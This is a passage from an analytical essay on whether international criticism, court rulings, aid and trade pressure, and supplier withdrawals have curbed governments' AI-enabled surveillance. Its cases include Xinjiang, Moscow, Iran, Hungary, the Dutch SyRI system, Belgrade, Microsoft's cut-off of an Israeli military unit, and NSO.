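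### Xinjiang since the UN assessment

Police in Xinjiang had used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform for years before the UN published its assessment of the region in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2018) found procurement notices for the software dating from August 2016. OHCHR (2022) described a system that could flag people for downloading Islamic material or contacting someone abroad. It also found that officials had broad powers with little independent oversight, and that the focus on Muslims was probably discriminatory.

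It is unclear how much of this was AI. In the *Financial Times*, Yang (2019) reported that AI helped to put data into the platform, for example through face recognition cameras, but found no evidence of AI beyond that stage. The platform may therefore be closer to a very large database with fixed rules than to software that learns to predict behaviour.

China rejected the assessment as "completely illegal and void", according to CHRD's *China* (2026), a statement by a network that supports Chinese rights activists. China's tone later softened. *China willing to engage with UN rights body on Xinjiang* (Kashgar, 2024) reports that when the UN office repeated in August 2024 that many problematic laws and policies remained, a Chinese spokesperson replied that China was willing to cooperate "on the basis of mutual respect". Little seems to have followed, and in February 2026 Türk, the High Commissioner,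 said he regretted China's lack of follow-up.

Human Rights Watch (2026) finds that mass surveillance in Xinjiang continues, although some camps appear to have closed. The UN assessment probably did not cause the closures, since Chinese officials had already announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Earlier criticism is a more plausible influence. A UN committee questioned China about the camps in August 2018, while journalists and campaigners were publishing evidence of them.

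Even so, not everyone was released when the camps closed. Human Rights Watch reports that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison, and CHRD puts the average sentence for Uyghurs and Kazakhs in the region at 15 years, more than double the national average. An Associated Press reporter who toured Xinjiang in 2021 saw much less razor wire and fewer visible cameras, but found that people were still afraid. Prisons and less visible policing seem to have replaced the camps that critics had shown in satellite images. But the authorities may always have planned to move from mass detention to routine control, in which case the criticism had no effect.

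Chinese authorities have kept funding the surveillance. C4ADS, an American research group that works from public records, examined Chinese government documents from 2024 and 2025 and describes a 2024 contract for a vocational school in Xinjiang where face recognition hardware tracks students' movements, meals and curfews (C4ADS, 2026). A later C4ADS study drew on 112,077 procurement records from Xinjiang, dated September 2020 to April 2025. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, conclude from it that the surveillance is only growing. The records begin two years before the UN assessment, so the total does not show whether purchases sped up or slowed down afterwards.

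### Moscow after the Glukhin judgment

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in September 2017. It had about 175,000 by September 2020 and more than 220,000 in 2022.

Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. A week later the police arrested him, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in July 2023, finding no pressing social need to use face recognition against him. Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the court called the technology highly intrusive but did not rule it out.

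Nothing suggests that the police changed their practice. *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*, a July 2026 report by CIVICUS, a global alliance of campaigning groups, ranks Russia second to China in its use of face recognition. According to the report, the authorities use the technology to stop people who have protested before from joining new protests. That is worse than what happened to Glukhin, who was able to hold his protest before the police came.

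This case is weak evidence of whether censure works on a government that cares what its critics think. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia stopped answering the court that month, and in June it passed a law under which it would not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March. Russia had therefore decided to ignore the ruling before it was issued. The war also gave the police new reasons to use the cameras, such as finding men who had avoided the draft.

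Russians had tried their own courts first. Alena Popova, a women's rights campaigner, sued over the cameras after the police used one to identify her at a protest. A Moscow court dismissed her case in November 2019, and the city connected the rest of its cameras the following year.

### Iran's surveillance of women's dress

Iran uses several kinds of technology to enforce the compulsory headscarf. *Iran using drones, advanced tech in crackdown on women's rights* (Greyman-Kennard) reports that the authorities began flying drones and using new face recognition software in Tehran in April 2024. The UN fact-finding mission also reported face recognition at the entrance gate of Amirkabir University. A police app called Nazer lets approved members of the public report a woman without a headscarf in a vehicle. They can add the place, date, time and number plate (AccessWDUN, 2025).

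The mission criticised Iran more than once, which allows a rough comparison over time. The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report on Oppression of Women in Iran* recounts its September 2024 finding that the state had stepped up enforcement in the two years since Mahsa Amini died in police custody. The same month, the police extended Nazer to cover ambulances, taxis and public transport. When the mission reported again in March 2025, the authorities were still confiscating cars, according to Al-Monitor (2025). The first report had evidently not slowed the surveillance by then, although six months is a short time for a government to change course.

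One change between the two reports came in December 2024, when Iran's leaders suspended a new headscarf law days before it was due to take effect. The law would have introduced much heavier fines and required the police to use AI to identify offenders. Iran's domestic politics explain the decision better than foreign criticism does. President Masoud Pezeshkian had campaigned against harsh enforcement, many women were openly defying the rules, and officials feared a repeat of the mass protests of 2022. The existing cameras and the app also stayed in use. Criticism from abroad may have helped officials who already wanted to wait, but the evidence does not show that it did.

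Later changes will be even harder to attribute to naming, because Iran has since been at war with Israel and the United States. CIVICUS reports that Iran uses face recognition to track protesters, dissidents and women without headscarves, but doesn't say whether that use has risen or fallen since 2025.

### Face recognition at Hungary's Pride marches

Hungary's parliament passed a bill within a day on 18 March 2025, amending its laws on assemblies, petty offences and face recognition. The changes let the police ban Pride marches, made attending a banned march a petty offence and allowed face recognition in every petty-offence case. EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* explains that the police could previously use face recognition only for petty offences punishable by detention.

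Criticism came quickly, much of it from Hungary's allies. Hungarian rights groups, including the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), asked the European Commission to start legal proceedings. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance* reports that 17 EU countries called on Hungary in May to revise the measures. Terman's theory suggests that pressure from partners is most likely to work, but Viktor Orbán's government kept the law.

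The march went ahead in June 2025 despite the ban and became the country's largest anti-government demonstration in years, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. The police announced the following month that they would not punish people for attending. Fining a crowd of that size would have been impractical and unpopular, so the turnout explains the decision better than other governments' protests do. But ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers saw face recognition vans at the Budapest march and at a smaller one in Pécs, and that the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. About a year later the law was still in force.

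Hungary's new government, led by Péter Magyar, took office in May 2026. Lavers's *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from 'child protection' law* (2026) reports that parliament voted on 13 October to remove those provisions from the 2021 law, on which the 2025 Pride ban had relied. Removing them takes away the grounds for banning a march, but it does not by itself stop the police from using face recognition on someone accused of another petty offence. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had called the government's reforms an important step but an unfinished job. Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reports that rights campaigners praised the vote but still saw decisive gaps.

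Foreign critics can claim little credit for this. Hungarians voted Orbán out after 16 years over much more than Pride. Heute's *Ungarn kippt umstrittenes LGBTQ-Gesetz von Orban* (2026) links the October vote to EU law and the hope of EU money, both stronger incentives than embarrassment. Still, the criticism may have helped by making the law one that a new government wanting to repair relations with Europe would be expected to undo.

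### A Dutch fraud detector and Belgrade's cameras

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) matched official records to list people whom inspectors should investigate for welfare fraud. The ministry kept the risk model secret. Campaigning groups, the country's largest trade union and two well-known writers took the state to court. In September 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the judges a brief criticising the system's effect on poor neighbourhoods.

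In February 2020 the court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal and ended SyRI. This is the only one of these cases in which an international official criticised a specific system and the government then gave it up entirely.

Alston probably deserves only a small share of the credit. The case against SyRI was well advanced when Alston joined it, and the judges based their ruling on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts can apply directly. The government also had little to lose by giving up the system. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not caught a single fraudster, and Rotterdam's mayor had already withdrawn the city from a SyRI project. After the ruling, the government passed a broader law that lets public bodies pool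 and analyse data. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and it took effect in 2025. CIVICUS also lists the Netherlands among the European countries that use face recognition at protests.

Serbia's interior minister announced in early 2019 that Belgrade would get 1,000 cameras with face recognition, supplied by the Chinese company Huawei. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, requested documents about the project, published what it found and started a campaign called Thousands of Cameras. Serbia's data protection commissioner rejected the ministry's assessment of the risks. The government twice proposed a police law that would have made live face recognition legal, and withdrew it both times, in September 2021 and December 2022.

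Belgrade is a weaker test of international censure because the foreign critics were mostly European campaigning groups working with SHARE. The government also had other reasons to withdraw the first draft, since Serbia wants to join the EU and a general election was due in spring 2022. The cameras remain in place. The police have said they do not use the face recognition software, but outsiders cannot reliably check this.

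Amnesty reported in December 2024 that the Serbian authorities had also used phone extraction tools and spyware on activists and journalists. Türk named Serbia over surveillance this September, almost four years after the government withdrew its second bill on face recognition. Campaigners had blocked face recognition, which needed a new law, but the police and security services continued to use surveillance methods that didn't need one.

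### Prague airport, where the law was binding

Modern Diplomacy's *The Politics of AI Surveillance* reports that the Czech Republic had to end face recognition at Prague airport after six months because it violated the EU's AI Act. If this brief, second-hand account is right, a binding rule stopped the kind of surveillance that criticism alone has not stopped in Moscow or Xinjiang.

The same rule, Article 5 of the Act, applied to Hungary, but this did not stop Hungary from passing its law the month after the rule took effect. One reason is that Article 5 covers only live identification, and what counts as live is open to dispute. Liberties, a network of European civil liberties groups, argues that Hungary's system counts as live even though a forensic institute does the matching. A government that wants to keep its cameras can dispute this until a court decides. About a year after the law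 passed, ECNL wrote that nobody had successfully challenged it.

The difference between the two countries may lie in who could enforce the rule at home. In Prague, a local digital rights group, Iuridicum Remedium, had campaigned against the airport system for years, and the Czech data protection authority had examined it. It would also have been easier for the Prague police to switch off an airport camera system than for Orbán to abandon a law that his party had used to rally its voters.

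### Whether courts and campaigners explain the difference

The table compares the cases. "Free campaigners" means that local groups could investigate the system and criticise it publicly. The state may have harassed them, but it did not shut them down.

| System | Main outside critic | What happened next | What else could explain it | Free campaigners | Court or regulator that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
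| Xinjiang police platform | UN human rights office, 2022 | Surveillance continues; some camps closed | Officials announced the closures in 2019 | No | No |
| Moscow face recognition | European Court of Human Rights, 2023 | Police still use it against protesters | Russia had already rejected the court | No | No |
| Iran's headscarf surveillance | UN fact-finding mission, 2024 and 2025 | Surveillance continued; a harsher law was suspended | Defiance at home and fear of protests | No | No |
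| Hungary's Pride law | 17 EU countries, 2025 | No fines for marchers; grounds for the ban removed in 2026; repeal of the face recognition rule unconfirmed | Size of the march, new government, EU money | Yes | Doubtful |
| Dutch SyRI | UN rapporteur, 2019 | Ended in 2020 | Court ruling; the system found no fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Belgrade cameras | European digital rights groups | Two bills withdrawn; cameras remain | Election, hopes of joining the EU | Yes | Partly |
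| Prague airport | None needed | Reportedly ended in 2025 | Binding EU law | Yes | Yes |

Governments made concessions only where campaigners were free to work. They gave up the whole system only in the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, where a court or regulator could also force them to. In Serbia and Hungary, campaigners had some success, but there was no decisive ruling and the police kept the equipment. This fits research finding that criticism works through people inside the country. It also suggests that campaigners make a system politically awkward and a court or regulator ends it.

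With seven cases, this is only a hypothesis. If free campaigners made no difference, the chance that the four governments that gave ground would be exactly the four with free campaigners is 1 in 35. That figure counts Hungary as having given ground. If Hungary keeps face recognition for petty offences and critics count it as a failure, the chance that the three remaining successes would all fall in countries with free campaigners rises to about 1 in 9.

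Other explanations fit just as well. All four governments that gave ground belong to the EU or want to join it, and none of the other three does. The four also face elections in which voters can punish them. Because these influences occur together in the seven cases, their effects can't be separated. Adding a country far from the EU with free campaigners and independent courts would help. Brazil is one such country, and CIVICUS cites a local project there that has documented 535 face recognition schemes.

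The systems also differed in how much their governments needed them. SyRI covered a few neighbourhoods and had found no fraud, and Serbia's bills would have legalised something the police said they weren't using. By contrast, the Chinese Communist Party treats control of Xinjiang as a central security goal. The successes may therefore show only that critics can embarrass a government into giving up something it barely needs.

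The selection problem also affects this table, which on a naive reading suggests that governments change less when international bodies object more forcefully. The UN condemned Xinjiang in its strongest terms because the abuse there was so severe, while the milder intervention in the Dutch case was part of a lawsuit that campaigners might have won anyway. The sample is also biased towards well-known cases. Campaigners publicise their victories, but nobody hears about a minister who decided against buying a system for fear of criticism, and Kaire thinks this deterrent effect matters most.

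The cases also fit poorly with Hendrix and Wong's finding that criticism is associated with better conduct in autocracies. Their reasoning may still hold, since it depends on foreign critics telling people something they did not know, and residents already knew about much of this surveillance. Moscow's mayor announced the city's cameras on an official website, and police in Xinjiang advertised for the platform in public tenders.

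### What citizens think once they know

Criticism from abroad can still work through public opinion if people learn what a system is for and turn against it. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao, 2022) tested how such information affects support. China's social credit systems are a form of data-driven control but not mainly AI, since they consist mostly of records and blacklists that officials use to reward or punish people and firms. In an experiment with 750 students in three regions, support fell among those who read about the system's potential for repression but did not rise among those who read about its contribution to social order. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 Chinese internet users, those who had heard of the system through state media supported it more.

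The experiment is strong evidence that some support for surveillance in China depends on not knowing how the state could use it. But the participants were students, who are younger and better educated than most citizens, and they answered straight after reading the information. A lower rating in a questionnaire also does not mean that anyone will protest. The survey of internet users shows only a correlation, and people who already trust the government may be more likely to choose state media.

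Who delivers the information also matters. The students did not read a condemnation by a foreign government. In Gruffydd-Jones's experiment on women's rights, American criticism made Chinese respondents less dissatisfied. Both results make sense if people respond to facts about repression but resist lectures from a rival. Critics who want to change minds in China might therefore do better to publish a leaked manual than a statement by a foreign minister.

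Knowing about unfairness doesn't always turn people against a technology. In a Pew Research Center survey published in March 2022, 46 percent of Americans said widespread police use of face recognition would be a good idea for society and 27 percent a bad one, with the rest unsure. Yet about two thirds expected the police to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more than others. Many people evidently expected unequal use and did not oppose the technology, perhaps because they thought it would also solve crimes or would mostly affect someone else.

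Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that acceptance of face recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. Some of the gap may reflect respondents' caution about criticising an authoritarian state, although an online survey reduces that problem. If the difference is real, a campaign that embarrasses a German minister might not worry a Chinese official, because the Chinese public would not be angry.

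Hungary is the only one of these cases with any sign of people acting against a surveillance law. The 2025 march took place after the government had legalised face recognition against the marchers. But the crowd was protesting against the ban and against Orbán, and there is no way to tell how many came because of the cameras. In a survey in the CIVICUS report, half of the respondents were concerned about AI surveillance in public spaces, but they were civil society organisations, which are likely to worry more than the average voter.

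### What would settle the question

Researchers need a list of cases that were not chosen for their outcomes. They could collect every published letter from UN special procedures that objects to a particular surveillance system, record whether the government had cut the system back two years later, and compare those systems with similar ones that no letter had criticised. If governments cut back 10 percent of the uncriticised systems and 20 percent of the criticised ones, detecting the difference would take about 200 systems in each group. That would probably require several years of letters, and the selection problem would remain unless the researchers matched the systems well. Even so, the comparison would be far better evidence than seven famous cases.

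Türk's September speech allows a smaller test that could start now, because he named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia together, so the critic and the timing are the same for all three. If campaigners and courts matter, Serbia should be the first to change anything, and Myanmar's army should change nothing. Researchers would have to record what each government is using today, before memories fade and web pages disappear.

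The procurement records from Xinjiang could also show whether surveillance spending slowed after the UN assessment in August 2022. They cover 56 months, 32 of them after the assessment. If officials had kept buying surveillance equipment at a steady rate, about 57 percent of the surveillance contracts would date from those 32 months. A much lower share would suggest that spending had slowed, although officials might also have stopped publishing sensitive tenders. Researchers could check for this by seeing whether ordinary contracts disappeared too.

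Hungary's parliament could soon provide clear evidence of whether international criticism can limit government use of AI. If it restores the old rule, which let police use face recognition only for petty offences punishable by detention, critics of the surveillance will have got what they asked for, though only after an election. If it keeps the 2025 rule now that Pride is no longer the target, the objections of 17 governments will have helped the marchers without limiting police use of face recognition.

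## Whether censure can bring costs through aid, trade and technology suppliers

The hope of getting EU money for undoing Orbán's laws probably influenced Hungary's new government more than the objections of 17 countries did. But criticism can itself persuade a donor, buyer, investor or supplier to withhold something a government wants.

Losing aid, trade or technology can stop a government misusing AI only if the government finds the loss hard to replace and cares more about it than about the surveillance. Researchers have measured how donors, buyers and investors react to censure. They know much less about how easily governments replace what they lose, and very little about whether the loss makes governments treat people better.

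### Aid after a UN resolution

James Lebovic and Erik Voeten studied aid to developing countries in *The Cost of Shame* (2009), using data that end in the early 2000s. After the UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution against a country, the World Bank and other international lenders gave it substantially less aid. Total aid from individual governments did not fall.

Lebovic and Voeten think the resolutions gave the lenders political cover. The World Bank's founding rules require it to keep politics out of lending, so officials who wanted to punish an abusive government could point to a UN decision. But many of the governments that voted in the UN Commission on Human Rights also help run the Bank, and a 1977 US law requires American representatives there to oppose most loans to gross violators of human rights. The vote and the loss of a loan may therefore both result from a decision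 Washington had already made.

The World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda in August 2023 over a harsh new anti-homosexuality law. It resumed lending in 2025 after adding safeguards to its own projects, though the law was still in force.

Individual donors react more mildly. Vadlamannati, Janz and Berntsen, in *Human Rights Shaming and FDI*, cite a finding by Justin Esarey and Jacqueline DeMeritt that UN condemnation is associated with lower aid from individual governments when the condemned country had been receiving little. In *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021), Adhikari found that Western donors sent more aid through non-governmental organisations after a condemnation, especially when the media covered it, but did not cut what they gave the government. Dietrich and Murdie (2017), in *Human rights shaming through INGOs and foreign aid delivery*, found the same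 shift after criticism by rights organisations between 2004 and 2010, though only among smaller donors. The shift takes some money out of the criticised government's control but has little other effect on it.

Critics can't use aid to pressure China, Russia or the Gulf states, which don't depend on it. Aid matters more where donors pay for the surveillance. Privacy International found in 2020 that an EU fund had bought phone interception equipment for Niger, and the EU's ombudsman later faulted the European Commission for not properly assessing the human rights risks of such projects. In cases like that, a donor can refuse to pay for the equipment.

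### Lost customers and investors

Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2016), in *Human Rights, NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, studied whether criticism by rights organisations reduces a country's exports. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and factors such as the distance between them, and added the exporter's record on physical integrity rights and how often rights organisations had criticised it. In their data, which covered 1990 to 2008, abuse damaged exports only when it attracted criticism, and even then not when the buyers were themselves abusive.

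The estimates in Peterson, Murdie and Asal's *Supplemental appendix* allow a rough calculation for a country with the worst abuse score, 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. If rights organisations go from never criticising it to criticising it nine times in a year, its exports to countries that respect rights fall by about a fifth. Sanctions imposed by the buyer's own government are associated with a fall of about 23 percent. The model controls for sanctions, so the fall after criticism is in addition to any fall from sanctions. This is the best statistical evidence that publicity can reduce a country's trade when no government has ordered anyone to stop buying.

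But a criticized country may sell to other buyers instead. When Peterson and colleagues compared each country's total exports with its own past, they found no clear fall, and they suggest that criticism may reshape trade more than reduce it. Suppose a country sells 40 percent of its exports to rights-respecting buyers and loses a fifth of those sales. If it sells the same goods elsewhere at a 10 percent discount, it loses less than 1 percent of its export income. The appendix also weakens the claim about buyers, because its margins of error are too wide to show that the effect of criticism itself depends on the buyer's record.

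*Avoiding the Spotlight* (2013), by Colin Barry, Chad Clay and Michael Flynn, found that in developing countries between 1994 and 2004, criticism by rights organisations was associated with less foreign direct investment, the money that firms put into factories, mines and offices abroad. McAdam (2013), in *Political scientist tracks human rights*, adds that foreign investment tended to be higher where governments respected rights more.

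Vadlamannati and colleagues studied more countries (165) over a longer period (1977 to 2013). They found no clear effect from criticism by rights organisations, although their data on it began only in 1990. A UN resolution was associated with about 49 percent less investment the following year, but milder UN steps, such as a critical statement by the chair, made no difference. A clearly worse human rights record was associated with only 15 percent less investment, so investors seem to react more to the condemnation than to the abuse.

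The 49 percent is probably too high. Vadlamannati and colleagues also report that a resolution cuts investment by 145 percent when press coverage is at its maximum. A cut of more than 100 percent suggests they read changes in the logarithm of investment directly as percentages, and if so, the 49 percent should be about 39. Their main controls include whether a country was at war, but not how severe the war was or whether the country was under economic sanctions, so some investors may have been responding to the fighting or the sanctions rather than the resolution.

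Without press coverage, a resolution had no detectable effect. The effect became clear only when *The New York Times* had reported on a country's abuses more than about 20 times in the year, compared with an average of seven. If this carries over to AI, a resolution on face recognition that no newspaper covers will not deter investors.

Myanmar is a useful case because the criticism came years before the sanction. Levi Strauss pulled out in 1992, three months after the Commission criticised the military government. Liz Claiborne, Eddie Bauer and Macy's followed, and many firms had left before the United States banned new investment in 1997. But the oil companies Total and Unocal stayed to build a gas pipeline, and the army kept direct power until 2011. A clothing brand has customers who might boycott it and can have its shirts sewn in another country, while a gas company can't move the gas.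 Like the gas company, most firms that sell cameras to the police have no shoppers who might boycott them.

Governments can also protect themselves from the economic effects of censure with little effort, by joining treaties. In openDemocracy's *Are human rights treaties a "reputational umbrella" for foreign investment?*, Garriga uses data on 135 developing countries from 1982 to 2011 to argue that ratifying human rights treaties gives companies cover to invest even in the worst violators. A government that signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty might get the same benefit.

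All these studies measure what a government loses after being criticized, and none tracks how it then treats people. Research on sanctions is discouraging on that question. Reed Wood, using data from 1976 to 2001, and Dursun Peksen, in *Better or Worse?* (2009), both found more repression in countries under economic sanctions. Those sanctions often hurt whole populations and gave governments new unrest to put down. A company that refuses to store a spy agency's recordings may lose money itself but makes nobody else poorer, so this objection has less force against pressure from suppliers.

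### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Losing a technology supplier can take away a government's means of surveillance, whereas losing trade reduces its income. Few police forces make their own cameras, chips or face recognition software, and many agencies rent storage and computing power from cloud companies, which can cut off service in minutes. Campaigners can hold these companies to their own terms of service and to the human rights duties that the UN Working Group's 2025 report sets out for firms that sell AI.

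In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, the AP's evidence included internal company data on storage and AI translation. In May Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August *The Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military unit specialising in electronic intelligence, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store phone calls intercepted from civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

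Nine days after the article, Microsoft hired a law firm to review the allegations and noted that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September, fifty days after the article, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

No government or court had ordered Microsoft to do this, so it is the clearest case of publicity changing a supplier's conduct without a sanction. In early July Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, had named Microsoft among companies she accused of supporting the occupation, but this formal UN criticism had not been enough. *The Guardian*, through its sources, reported facts that Microsoft said it lacked. Smith thanked the newspaper and explained that the company had checked its own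 business records but not its customer's files. Protests by Microsoft employees also put pressure on managers.

SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* reports that Microsoft's review confirmed mass surveillance, but the company's president, Brad Smith, said only that the evidence supported elements of the Guardian's article. Microsoft cut off some services to one Israeli military unit and kept its other business with the Israeli government.

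The surveillance may well have continued elsewhere. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article and planned to store it with Amazon. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Amazon now holds the data, and EFF, an American digital rights group, says the company never acknowledged its request for information. The newspaper had put the Israeli military's data on Microsoft's Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes, which would fit on fewer than 600 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, so Israel could store the calls itself. The unit would have found it harder to replace the AI translation and search, which need far more equipment.

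Microsoft finished its review in June 2026 and found that Israel had used the company's cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza (Nagraj, *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance*, 2026). The company also promised stronger oversight of national security agencies that use its products (Arab News, *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls*, 2026). That could affect governments other than Israel's, but customers will see the effect only if Microsoft refuses to serve one of them.

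Serbia lost a supplier in a similar way. Amnesty published a report on phone extraction there in December 2024. Two months later, the Israeli company Cellebrite said it had stopped some Serbian customers from using its tools. Türk was still criticising Serbia's surveillance 19 months later. It is unclear whether the police had found another extraction tool or were relying on other methods.

### Export listings of Chinese surveillance firms

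In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition firm SenseTime. American firms need a licence to sell to anyone on the list, and officials can refuse one.

The listing hurt the companies less than one might expect. Hikvision had stockpiled parts and replaced American chips with others, and its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 81 billion in 2021. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime shortly before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. The company postponed the sale but completed it within weeks, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers.

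Surveillance in Xinjiang continued, according to contracts that C4ADS examined. Hikvision reportedly ended its contracts on five projects in the region in late 2024, five years after the listing. This was a real concession, and commercial worries abroad probably contributed to it. But the cameras were already installed by then, and other Chinese firms could maintain them.

It is nearly impossible to separate the effect of the listing from that of publicity, because the press coverage never stopped. Journalists and UN experts had criticised the camps for more than a year before October 2019, and Hikvision still kept its Xinjiang contracts, which suggests that publicity alone had little effect on the vendor. The listing also came days before trade talks between the US and China, so Beijing could easily treat it as a move in a trade war.

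### NSO, the nearest precedent outside AI

NSO's Pegasus spyware is not an AI system, but governments buy it much as they buy AI systems. Investigations into it appeared in July 2021, and the United States put NSO on the Entity List that November. The months in between give a rough idea of what publicity did by itself. Amazon shut down accounts linked to NSO within days, but the company kept its government customers and still had investors.

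The listing did more damage. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. Israeli newspapers reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The American defence company L3Harris planned to buy NSO's technology, but the plan collapsed in 2022 after the White House objected. The Commerce Department might not have listed NSO without the publicity, although it also mentioned attacks on embassy workers, which gave it a reason of its own.

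The US listing crippled NSO but affected its customers less. Investigators found Pegasus attacks on activists and journalists in Jordan as late as 2023. Other governments could buy rival products such as Predator, sold by a group of companies called Intellexa. The United States listed Intellexa too in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on it in 2024. Researchers then saw Predator's servers go offline and later reappear. The spyware market stayed open, and the US government kept buying from it. In 2024 its immigration agency signed a contract with another maker, Paragon.

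### Where a refused government can turn

Chinese firms are the obvious alternative for a government that loses a Western supplier. By Feldstein's count, they already served about twice as many countries as American firms did, and Chinese state banks often finance the purchases. Uganda's police confirmed in 2019 that they had bought a camera network from Huawei for $126 million. Uganda's heavy dependence on Western aid gave donors leverage over its budget, but they had no leverage over the camera purchase.

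A government can also do without a vendor. Anyone can download ArcFace, a well-regarded face recognition method, along with trained models, and the licence will not stop a secret police force from using them. Freely available language models can sort intercepted messages on a ministry's own computers, where no supplier can switch them off. Running such a system across a whole city is harder because it takes engineers, reliable cameras and a clean database. China and Israel have all of these, but a poorer state may have to pay a company for them, and that company could still withdraw.

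Governments also protect their vendors and their access to technology. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets it retaliate against companies that help enforce those sanctions. Israel has lobbied Washington on NSO's behalf. According to *The Guardian*, Google and Amazon's contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government forbids them to cut off its access, even if the government breaks their terms of service. If other governments copy that clause, a vendor that withdraws services, as Microsoft did, will be in breach of contract.

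Still, a new supplier may be slower or worse, and moving years of data is risky. When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or limited face recognition sales to American police in June 2020, this had little effect on police because specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already dominated that market. Withdrawal hurts most where a few firms control something scarce, which is much truer of the most advanced chips and the largest cloud services than of cameras. So suppliers have more power over a state that wants to transcribe every phone call than over one that wants to match faces against a short list of protesters. They also have little power over what they have already sold. *The New York Times* found in 2020 that a police computing centre in Xinjiang was running on chips from Intel and Nvidia, which neither company could take back.

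### What would settle the question

In the Microsoft case, it is unclear where the recordings went. They were on servers in the Netherlands, so European data protection authorities could ask Microsoft for its records of the transfer, which would show the date and perhaps the destination. Only insiders could say whether the unit kept using AI to search the calls after the transfer.

Israel's shorter export list offers a better test of whether governments replace one spyware supplier with another. About 65 countries lost the right to buy Israeli cyber tools at roughly the same time. Researchers could use the forensic tests that groups such as the Citizen Lab publish to check how many of those that had used Pegasus were using another company's spyware two years later. If most were, cutting off a supplier mainly moves business to its competitors. The test would miss governments whose new spyware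 nobody has detected.

To separate the effect of publicity from that of sanctions, researchers would need cases of each without the other. They could list every surveillance system that the press or the UN has exposed since about 2015 and sort them by whether a supplier's withdrawal, an export listing, both or neither followed. They would then record whether the agency was still doing the same kind of surveillance two years later, with any supplier. If 90 percent of agencies carried on after publicity alone and 70 percent after a withdrawal, about 60 cases of each would be enough to detect the difference. There may not yet be 60 known withdrawals, so the comparison might have to include spyware and phone extraction tools as well as AI.

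The Xinjiang procurement records could show whether controls on chips have more effect than listings of firms, because the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, partway through the period the records cover. Researchers could count how many police tenders specified American chips before and after that date, and check whether the later ones specified Chinese chips or smaller systems. A switch to Chinese chips at the same scale would mean the police had found another supplier, while smaller systems would mean the controls had limited what the police could do.
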